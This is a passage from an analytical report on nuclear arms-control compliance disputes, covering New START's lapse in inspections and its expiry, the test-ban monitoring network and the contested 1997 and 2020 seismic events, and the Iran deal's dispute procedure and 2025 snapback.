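The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called these steps "proportionate" and "reversible". They were proportionate because each withheld something Russia was already withholding, and reversible because the United States could reissue a visa or resume sending data. It told Russia in advance that it would do so if Russia returned to compliance. The United States also continued to notify Russia of major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement.

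The measures did not bring the inspectors back, mainly because they took away little that Russia still wanted. Revoking visas took nothing from a government that had sent no inspectors for three years, and Russia could learn a good deal about American forces from public sources. In Iklé's terms the response was restorative, since it only put the two sides back on an equal footing. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented this as a purpose in itself, saying that Russia should not receive benefits from a treaty it refused to abide by. Breaking the limits would have put more pressure on Moscow, but Washington wanted to keep those limits above all.

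Until June, American officials could say that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from coming. Once the United States revoked the inspectors' visas that month, Russia's complaint about access was true, although Russia could still have ended the noncompliance that prompted the revocation.

### Counting Russian warheads from outside

In its last declaration, for 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Replacing one single-warhead missile with a four-warhead missile would have raised the total to 1,552. A small excess was therefore always possible, and notifications and inspections would have helped to reveal it.

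The State Department became less certain that Russia was within the limits as that declaration aged. *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double* (Korda, 2023) reports that the department judged Russia was probably under the warhead limit at the end of 2022. A later assessment, quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*, found no significant activity above the limits as of July 2023 but warned that American confidence "will diminish over time". In January 2025 the department had "high confidence" that Russia had done nothing large-scale above the limits in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times.

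The department called this a serious concern but did not declare that Russia had broken the limit. It said Russia's conduct did not threaten American national security. In December 2024 Russia had again promised to respect the limits, but it declined to discuss the American doubts or supply information that might have eased them. The report also says that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty about the exact number.

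This was a careful use of weak evidence, but a less careful government could have based an accusation on it. Suppose American analysts could estimate Russian warheads to within 5 per cent. If Russia really had 1,549, their estimate could fall anywhere between about 1,472 and 1,626, so Russia could appear to be 76 warheads over the limit of 1,550 while complying with it. Differences in counting can also mislead. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites an outside estimate of 1,718 deployed Russian warheads in 2025, but that figure is not directly comparable with the limit because of the treaty's rule for counting bombers.

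### The treaty expires

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally answered. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, he told The New York Times in January 2026 that "if it expires, it expires", and that the United States would get a better agreement.

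New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping the limits informally for six months. The Kremlin confirmed this, but American officials did not. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day his under secretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said that a future agreement must cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones New START left out, and address China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part in disarmament talks at that stage. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

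Little came of this over the following months. In June, Ryabkov said that Moscow had noticed American signals about possible talks but that no dialogue was under way (Rossiyskaya Gazeta 2026, *Рябков*). In August, a source told Kommersant that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (Kommersant 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*). By 28 September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

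On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, but Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The leaders also gave no timetable (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). A day later Ryabkov said there were no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant's *Рябков*, 2026). Neither Washington nor Moscow appears to have announced exceeding the old limits, but they no longer have to publish their numbers.

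### Did the separation preserve restraint?

Keeping the limits separate from the dispute over inspections probably preserved restraint for three years. If Washington had suspended the whole treaty in 2023, both sides would have been free to add warheads while the United States was arming Ukraine in its war with Russia. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months, and that Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. Both could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers much faster.

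The treaty may not be the only reason both governments stayed within its limits. Both had planned their new weapons around those limits, and adding warheads takes money and disrupts submarine patrols. Each could also expect the other to notice a large build-up by satellite and respond. These reasons for restraint did not depend on inspections, which helps explain why the limits lasted without them.

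The dispute over inspections did not end the treaty either. New START had a fixed end date, and the Trump administration's main objections in 2026 concerned China and short-range weapons, which the treaty had never covered. But the dispute made a replacement harder to negotiate, because the commission had stopped meeting and each side had less reliable knowledge of the forces under negotiation. Russia had kept the limits after suspending inspections, but it tied arms control talks to the war. Ryabkov said in 2023 that Russia would not discuss arms control in isolation from its other grievances.

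Only Lavrov's conditional promise remains. The two countries have no agreed data to show whether the United States has met the condition, and no commission to hear a complaint. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a future agreement that relies on satellites, with the parties cooperating to make their weapons easier to see. Satellites could verify the numbers of launchers and bombers without on-site visits, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile, so verifying a new limit of 1,550 warheads would still require inspectors.

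## The nuclear test moratorium: a voluntary pledge with neutral monitoring

Unlike New START, which was legally binding but lost its inspectors, the ban on nuclear testing has never become binding, yet an international organisation monitors it with a worldwide network of sensors. Early data from this network helped clear Russia of a suspected test in 1997. In 2026 its data could not settle an American accusation against China, because the alleged explosion was too small.

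### A treaty that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. The negotiators in Geneva needed unanimity but did not reach it, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted the text instead, in September 1996. By September 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and Kommersant put the number of ratifications at 179.

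The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because all 44 states listed in it must ratify it first, and nine have not. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin said he was mirroring the United States, whose Senate had voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations.

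The restraint of the major powers therefore rests mostly on national pledges. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Any of them could resume testing without breaking a treaty in force. Their signatures still have some legal effect, because under general treaty law a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join.

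### Four kinds of sensor

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), based in Vienna, has been building the International Monitoring System since the 1990s. In February 2026 it had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, the CTBTO (2026) reported. They use four technologies:

- Seismic stations record waves travelling through rock, from earthquakes as well as explosions.
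- Hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans.
- Infrasound stations record sound in the air that is too low for people to hear.
- Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect gases such as xenon.

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound sensors can show when and where something happened and roughly how strong it was. Only radionuclide sensors can prove that an explosion was nuclear, and an underground test may leak nothing for them to detect.

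The stations send their recordings to a data centre in Vienna, which passes them on to any signatory that wants them, along with bulletins listing the events its analysts have located. Russia and China receive the same recordings as the United States. The analysts screen out events that look clearly natural, but the treaty leaves the final judgement on every event to the member states, for two good reasons. A government that makes an accusation may rely on satellite images or intercepted messages that the organisation does not have. The organisation also depends on the countries that host its stations, and a host it accused of cheating might stop sending data. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a missile range in northern Russia, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data for days. Russian officials said that sending the data was voluntary.

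The system can identify a nuclear explosion of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb, and it detected all six of North Korea's declared tests (CTBTO (2026)). *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang (2026)) cites a study from an American weapons laboratory which found that recordings of past explosions at a known test site may make it possible to detect new ones there of a few tonnes or less.

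For anything smaller or more doubtful, the treaty provides for on-site inspections, but only once it enters into force. A state would submit its evidence to a 51-member executive council, which would have 96 hours to decide and would need 30 votes to send inspectors. The inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres.

### The earthquake under the Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested many of its weapons. American analysts suspected a test because satellites had shown activity at the test site that resembled test preparations, and initial analyses suggested an explosion in the area. The Clinton administration asked Moscow to explain, and newspapers were reporting the suspicion by the end of the month. Russia denied testing and said there had been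 an earthquake. The accusation came at a bad time for the treaty's supporters, because President Clinton was about to send it to the Senate.

Seismologists first located the event by comparing when its waves reached different stations. Records from more stations placed it under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. A secret test there would have required an operation at sea, unconnected with anything the satellites had seen.

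Researchers then looked at the shape of the signal. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction and produces mainly compressional waves, while in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other, which produces strong shear waves. The new event had much stronger shear waves than earlier Soviet tests at Novaya Zemlya that a station at Kevo in northern Finland had recorded. Researchers also found a smaller tremor from about the same place some four hours later. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, and a second secret test on the same day would have been hard to explain.

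In early November the CIA released the findings of a panel of outside experts, which concluded that the event was almost certainly not nuclear and was unrelated to the activity at the test site. The agency still would not say for certain that it was an earthquake, although independent seismologists had by then largely concluded that it was.

Clearing Russia took eleven weeks, even with good data. It was possible because scientists outside both governments could examine the recordings, and because nobody could suspect Russia of tampering with instruments in Finland or Norway. The United States could also drop the charge without taking Moscow's word for anything. But the recordings did not show what Russian scientists had been doing at the test site that summer. Russia said it carried out only experiments the treaty allowed there, and nobody could verify this using seismic stations abroad.

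### What counts as zero

The treaty bans any "nuclear explosion" without defining the term. Early in the negotiations, the United States wanted to allow experiments that released nuclear energy equal to about two kilograms of TNT, and Russia favoured a limit of about ten tonnes. In August 1995 Clinton backed a "zero yield" ban, with no such allowance, and the other nuclear powers eventually accepted it. Liang explains that the negotiators understood the treaty to forbid any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction.

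In a supercritical chain reaction, each splitting atom causes on average more than one other to split. If the average is 0.9, one initial fission leads to about ten in all, and the reaction dies out. If the average is 1.1, the number keeps growing, and after a hundred generations there are about 14,000 fissions per generation for each initial one. The treaty permits experiments of the first kind, called subcritical, which weapons scientists use to study how plutonium behaves when chemical explosives compress it. It forbids the second kind, even if the scientists stop the reaction so early that it releases less energy than the chemical explosives did.

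An experiment can release some nuclear energy and still count as "zero yield". The line between permitted and prohibited experiments lies far below what the monitoring system can detect. Both kinds can take place underground in a steel vessel, and an observer would need instruments beside the vessel to tell them apart.

American charges against Russia concern this range. In May 2019 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping its moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. The following year, the State Department wrote that Russian experiments had produced nuclear yield. It published neither the dates nor the evidence, and Russia denied the charge. The department was more cautious about China at first. Liang quotes its August 2019 report, in which the department wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or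 experiments" the year before but did not call this a violation.

Some American critics of the treaty argue that Russia, and perhaps China, never accepted the American definition and may regard tests with very small yields as lawful. There is little evidence for this. Russian officials have said publicly that the treaty bans explosions of any yield, and the Arms Control Association maintains that all five major nuclear powers share this understanding. If they do, the dispute is about facts, and observers with the right instruments could settle it. If the critics are right, the governments would first need to agree on what they had banned.

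### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programmes. It was unclear what he had ordered. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing the weapons themselves, so some people thought he meant missile flight tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. But Trump also said Russia and China were testing in secret, which both denied. On 5 November Putin told his officials to prepare proposals on whether Russia should get ready to test.

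The order was a form of tit-for-tat, but it responded to conduct that only the United States said it had observed. If Washington believes that its rivals conduct experiments just above what the moratorium allows, "equal" might mean doing the same, and other countries could not tell whether the United States was still observing the moratorium. If "equal" means a full-scale explosion, other countries will know. Experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey 2025) expected other countries to follow and use the chance to catch up. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests and China 45 that are publicly known, so a new round would probably teach Chinese designers more than American ones.

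### The two tremors of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, Under Secretary of State DiNanno told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. The United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory.

The CTBTO replied the same day. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that the system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test on the date of the alleged test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, put the test at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, with a magnitude of about 2.75. The signal came from a station in Kazakhstan that is part of the CTBTO's own network (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear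 test*, 2026). Connecticut Public (2026) reported that Yeaw called the test "yield-producing" but would not say how large it had been.

Floyd then confirmed that the system had recorded "two very small seismic events", twelve seconds apart, at about that time. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said this data alone could not show what caused them. The coordinates he gave are about 60 kilometres apart, though positions for such weak signals are imprecise.

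DiNanno and Yeaw said that China had muffled the explosion by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. This is plausible. Liang cites a 2012 National Academy of Sciences report, according to which decoupling once reduced the apparent size of a test in salt by a factor of 70 and could be expected to reduce one in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40. China's earlier tests at Lop Nur, its test site in the west of the country, were in granite or other rock, so a 400-tonne explosion there might look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. But decoupling could be used to explain any weak signal, so its plausibility is not evidence that this one came from a bomb.

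Two outside studies did not settle the matter either. The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the time of the alleged test. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they might be in an explosion. NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look similar when the observations come mostly from one good station, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test on that date, though a country hiding a test would also have tried to hide it from satellites.

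The neutral data narrowed the argument by showing that the ground shook at the time the Americans named, and that the cause was not an ordinary underground test of 500 tonnes or more. In 1997 the seismologists had enough recordings to place that year's event under the sea, far from the test site, and they had earlier explosions to compare it with. This time the signals were weaker and came from the suspect area. People could reasonably find the charge likely or flimsy, depending on whether they already distrusted China or Washington.

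The military significance of the test depends on its size, which the United States has not disclosed. According to the National Academy of Sciences, tests just above the limit are useful mainly for checking safety and computer codes and for some simple designs. With tests of 100 to 1,000 tonnes, a country could work on better implosion weapons.

### No test so far, and no new pledge

China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Trump's order did come three months before the accusation, and DiNanno mentioned it just before he accused China. But the American suspicions date from at least 2019, and the United States does not seem to have acted on the order. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who opposes new tests, said in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps towards explosive testing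 that year, although he believed the White House was still exploring its options.

On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada, with sensors around them, to learn how to recognise a decoupled explosion (NNSA (2026)). The experiment was not a nuclear test, and a government that only wanted an excuse would have had little need for it. Better detection might strengthen or weaken future accusations, but it will do little to settle the one about 2020, because nobody can now collect more sensor data from that year.

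Russia's representative in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, told Kommersant in November that Moscow intended to keep its moratorium but would respond if the United States or any other state tested. He also said that Washington had no proof of secret Russian or Chinese tests and could not have any. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August that a resumption of testing could trigger "reciprocal tests and an arms race" (Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The monitoring system would show every signatory whether a full-scale explosion had occurred, so a real test is more likely to start that sequence than a misread tremor, unless a government decides, as Trump's order implies, to respond to tests that others cannot see.

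At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war but appear to have promised nothing on testing. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) notes that a senior State Department official had not ruled out a full-scale American test.

The governments could monitor the smallest experiments before the treaty enters into force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the American nuclear weapons complex, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. Measuring neutrons and gamma rays beside the vessel could show whether an experiment had stayed subcritical. The hosts would have to reveal something about their work, and a country could still run a forbidden experiment when no visitors were there. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*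 (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Trump administration was seeking such visits with China. They would help with this dispute only if they included Lop Nur and the Nevada test site and the visitors could bring their instruments.

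## The Iran nuclear deal: when the dispute procedure became a weapon

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had inspectors on the ground and a working procedure for disputes, both of which the test moratorium lacks. For more than three years the inspectors reported that Iran was staying within the main limits. The United States left the deal in May 2018 anyway. Iran then cited the dispute procedure to justify exceeding the limits, and in 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the same procedure to bring back United Nations sanctions.

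### Nuclear limits in exchange for sanctions relief

Iran concluded the deal, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It was a political agreement, so the treaty rules on material breach did not apply to it directly. But the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and attached its full text, and parts of that resolution bind every UN member.

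The deal's central limits were on uranium enrichment. Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share by removing the other atoms. For every 7 atoms of uranium-235, there are about 993 others in natural uranium, 184 in uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, 5 at 60 per cent, and fewer than one at weapons grade, which is about 90 per cent. Most of the work is therefore done at low enrichment levels, and uranium at 60 per cent needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

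Iran promised that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, which is enough for power reactors. It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kilograms of uranium), the compound that centrifuges process. For ten years it would run at most 5,060 older centrifuges at its Natanz plant. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. In January 2016, once inspectors had confirmed Iran's first steps, the old UN sanctions ended and the United States and the European Union lifted their main nuclear-related ones.

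### Inspectors who reported and governments that judged

The deal kept fact-finding separate from dispute handling. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate in Vienna, established the facts. Its inspectors had a long-term presence in Iran and used electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. The agency's director general reported regularly to its 35-nation board and to the Security Council, and could report at any time on an "issue of concern". In these reports, the agency gave quantities and percentages but did not rule on whether Iran had broken the deal.

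Disputes went to the Joint Commission, made up of the parties themselves. According to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, the commission met every quarter, and any participant could call a meeting within a week. Like the private consultative commissions of earlier arms treaties, it generally decided by consensus. The main exception was inspectors' access to suspicious sites, which five of the eight members could decide. The United States, the three European countries and the European Union together had exactly five votes, which fell to four after the American withdrawal.

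An early disagreement was over how much heavy water Iran could keep. Some reactors use heavy water, and it can help a country produce plutonium. Twice in 2016, inspectors found that Iran had slightly more than 130 tonnes. The deal said that Iran's needs "are estimated to be 130 metric tonnes" and that it would offer any excess for export. Iran argued that it could keep the excess until it found a buyer, while Western governments treated 130 tonnes as a limit. Inspectors could measure the heavy water to a tenth of a tonne, but their measurements could not settle which reading was right. Iran sent the surplus abroad both times, and nobody began a formal complaint.

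### Sixty-five days from complaint to sanctions

Paragraphs 36 and 37 of the deal set out what a participant could do if it thought another was not keeping its commitments.

1. It referred the matter to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it.
2. Any participant that was still dissatisfied could refer it to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. Alongside this step or instead of it, the accuser or the accused could ask for an Advisory Board of three people, one from each side and one independent. The board had 15 days to give an opinion, which was not binding.
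3. The Joint Commission had up to five days to consider that opinion.
4. If the complaining participant was still not satisfied, and itself considered the matter "significant non-performance", it could stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", notify the Security Council, or do both.
5. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Unless the Council adopted it, six earlier resolutions came back into force.

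The whole sequence could take as little as 65 days. But the participants could extend the first two stages by consensus, and Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism That Could Lead to the Snap Back* (2020) notes that the deal did not limit the number or length of these extensions.

The last stage became known as snapback. Normally a permanent member of the Security Council can veto new sanctions, as Russia or China might have done to protect Iran. Under snapback, the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions relief, so any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing it.

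No neutral body made a binding decision at any stage. The accuser decided whether it was satisfied and whether the failure was significant, and nothing required its response to be proportionate. Iran could notify the Council too, but only sanctions against Iran would result, so in practice its only recourse was to stop carrying out its commitments. The deal recorded Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to do so, which meant that a country using snapback to enforce the nuclear limits risked ending them.

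### Washington leaves while Iran complies

President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave the deal. That month the IAEA reported that Iran had about 124 kilograms of enriched uranium, under the limit of 203. Trump's administration had also twice certified Iranian compliance to Congress in 2017. Trump objected mainly that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. He also said that Iran had lied about its past weapons work, citing documents that Israel had taken from Tehran. By November the United States had restored its sanctions, including penalties for foreign companies that traded with Iran.

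The United States left the deal without using the dispute procedure. As a participant, it could have complained, waited 35 days, notified the UN Security Council and vetoed the resolution to continue sanctions relief. But it would have had to name a significant failure by Iran while inspectors were reporting that Iran was within the main limits, whereas it could leave without proving anything.

Iran stayed within its enrichment limits for another year, and its stockpile was about 174 kilograms in May 2019. Over that year its oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand. The Europeans set up a payment channel to keep some trade going, but most companies cared more about access to the American market.

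### Iran's reductions

On 8 May 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would no longer observe the limits on its stocks of enriched uranium and heavy water. He said Iran would take further steps every 60 days unless the remaining parties restored its oil and banking benefits. Iran relied on paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal. Paragraph 26 recorded Iran's statement that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. Foreign minister Javad Zarif said that Iran had triggered and exhausted the dispute procedure after the American withdrawal.

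Iran passed the stockpile limit on 1 July and the enrichment limit a week later. It dropped the restrictions on centrifuge research in September and resumed enrichment at the underground Fordow plant in November. In January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges.

| Date | Highest enrichment level (%) | Enriched uranium (kg) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
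| Limit under the deal | 3.67 | 203 | |
| May 2018 | 3.67 | 124 | The United States leaves |
| May 2019 | 3.67 | 174 | Iran announces its first reduction |
| February 2020 | 4.5 | 1,021 | The European complaint is pending |
| February 2021 | 20 | 2,968 | Iran cuts back inspections |
| June 2025 | 60 | More than 8,400 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites |

Iran's first steps looked much like lawful countermeasures. Iran announced them in advance, inspectors could measure them, and Iran could have reversed them by shipping uranium abroad, though it could not have undone what its engineers learned from testing better centrifuges. Countermeasures are supposed to target the state responsible for the breach, but Iran's steps were also meant to put pressure on the Europeans, who had not restored the sanctions and could not make Washington lift them.

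Iran also took later steps in response to acts outside the deal. After the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent, which Iran began in January 2021. It started enriching to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. By then, lifting the sanctions might not have been enough to bring Iran back within the deal's limits.

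### A complaint that stayed open for five years

On 14 January 2020 Britain, France and Germany (the E3) referred Iran's reductions in compliance to the Joint Commission. They said Iran had never triggered the dispute procedure itself and had no legal grounds for the reductions. Sanctions could have returned by 19 March if nobody had extended the deadlines, but the E3 wanted to save the deal. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* records that the participants extended the discussions on 23 January and again, indefinitely, on 4 February.

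In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback itself. It argued that Resolution 2231 listed it among the "JCPOA participants" and had no provision removing that status from a country that left. Opponents replied that the United States had announced it was "ceasing" its participation in the title of Trump's 2018 order. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the American claim, and the Council's presidents declined to act on it. Washington declared in September that the sanctions were back, but almost no other government agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

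Iran meanwhile reduced what the inspectors could see. In February 2021 it stopped the extra inspections and monitoring that the deal required. In June 2022 it removed 27 IAEA cameras after the agency's board criticised it for not cooperating with an investigation. In 2023 it barred several experienced inspectors. The agency could still measure the uranium at declared plants, but it lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what Iran had made and where it was. Inspectors who return after a gap may not be able to reconstruct that record, particularly for centrifuge parts, which fit in a small workshop.

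### Snapback in September 2025

Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the right to use snapback would expire with it. Because the process took 30 days, the E3 had to start it by about mid-September.

On 12 June, the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement, a separate obligation under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The finding concerned uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in on 22 June, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

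The E3 offered to extend the resolution if Iran restored access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not take up the offer, which would have required it to negotiate with a government that had just bombed it. On 28 August the E3 notified the Council in a letter that, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), cited a stockpile more than 40 times the limit, thousands of advanced centrifuges and the loss of monitoring.

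In early September Iran and the IAEA agreed on how inspections might resume. The agreement set no deadlines for Iran and does not seem to have satisfied the E3. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, five short of the number required, so the resolution failed without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also received four votes. The sanctions returned on 28 September, and Iran then abandoned its agreement with the IAEA.

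### Who still had the right to complain?

China, Iran and Russia called the European notification "null and void". According to Security Council Report, their reasons were that the E3 had sided with the United States after it left the deal, had kept some of their own sanctions, and had not exhausted the earlier stages of the procedure.

The last objection depended on which text governed. Paragraph 37 of the deal required a complaining participant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the procedure. The binding part of the resolution only "encourages" participants to use that procedure, and starts the 30-day period when a participant notifies the Council of what it "believes" is significant non-performance. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Britain's representative told the Council that the resolution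 required only such a notification. The E3 could also cite their January 2020 complaint, although it had been dormant for most of the time since. Iran replied in its own letter that the history of the procedure began earlier than the E3 claimed.

The other two objections relied on a broader principle. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that a party that disowns or fails to meet its obligations cannot keep the rights that come with them. Russia had already used this principle against the United States in 2020, when the argument was much stronger because Washington had renounced the whole deal. The E3 had never left the deal. They had kept sanctions that it required the European Union to lift in October 2023, and they justified this by citing Iran's own breaches.

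That was essentially the argument Iran had made in 2019. In 2025 Iran still maintained that it "has not breached" the deal, because it regarded its reductions as permitted. This defence was plausible at first, because paragraph 36 let a dissatisfied participant stop performing in whole or in part. But paragraph 26 only recorded what Iran had said it would do, and the other parties did not agree that it would be entitled to do so.

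Applying the Namibia principle strictly would have barred almost everyone from using the dispute procedure by 2025, though such a procedure is needed most when both sides have stopped meeting their obligations. Without the principle, a country could break a deal, wait for the other side to respond, and then use the procedure to punish that response. An independent judge could have asked who broke the deal first and whether each response was proportionate. An Advisory Board might have given an opinion on those questions, but the participants appear never to have convened one. The E3 had the better case in 2025 on the wording of the resolution.

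### Sanctions that some powers do not recognise

Resolution 2231 was to expire only if snapback had not already restored the old sanctions, so the dispute over the notification is also a dispute over which law applies now. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and most other members say the sanctions are in force, while Russia and China say the Council finished with the matter in October 2025.

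Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they have obstructed enforcement. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so the two countries were able to block the candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven Security Council members voted for it (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). The UN therefore has no independent experts to report who is breaking the sanctions.

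The inspectors have also lost most of their access. After a second American and Israeli bombing campaign began in February 2026, verification stopped everywhere except at the Bushehr power station. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association considered action there unlikely because Russia and China opposed it (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran answered that any "non-compliance" resulted from the attacks (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks (Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

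Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that this stockpile was still unaccounted for.

### What the inspectors achieved

The inspections remained useful after the United States left. Because the IAEA had reported that Iran was within its main limits, Washington could not persuade the other parties that Iran had wrecked the deal, and they stayed in it. Those reports also help explain why the United States was so isolated in 2020. When Iran did exceed the limits, nobody had to argue about whether it had or by how much. The dispute in January 2020 was about law and politics, and it avoided the kind of quarrel over secret evidence that delayed the INF dispute for years.

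But the inspectors could not repair a breach that the party responsible had announced on television. They also weighed Iran's uranium, while no neutral body measured whether Iran was getting the trade and banking access it had been promised. Iran had complained since 2016 that foreign banks were still avoiding it, but the Joint Commission could only discuss the matter.

Iran also controlled the inspectors' access and could reduce it to gain leverage. Reduced access brought back the factual disputes that inspections had prevented. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the IAEA said in June that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium at all. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that Britain accused Iran in September of accelerating its enrichment.

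The main accusations were true. The United States had restored the sanctions it promised to lift, and Iran had exceeded the limits it promised to keep. The United States did not base its withdrawal on any finding that Iran was violating those limits, so better evidence would probably not have prevented it. Iran did base its later reductions in compliance on an accusation, and the dispute procedure let Iran decide for itself how large a reduction the accusation justified.

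## The Montreal Protocol: violations handled without retaliation

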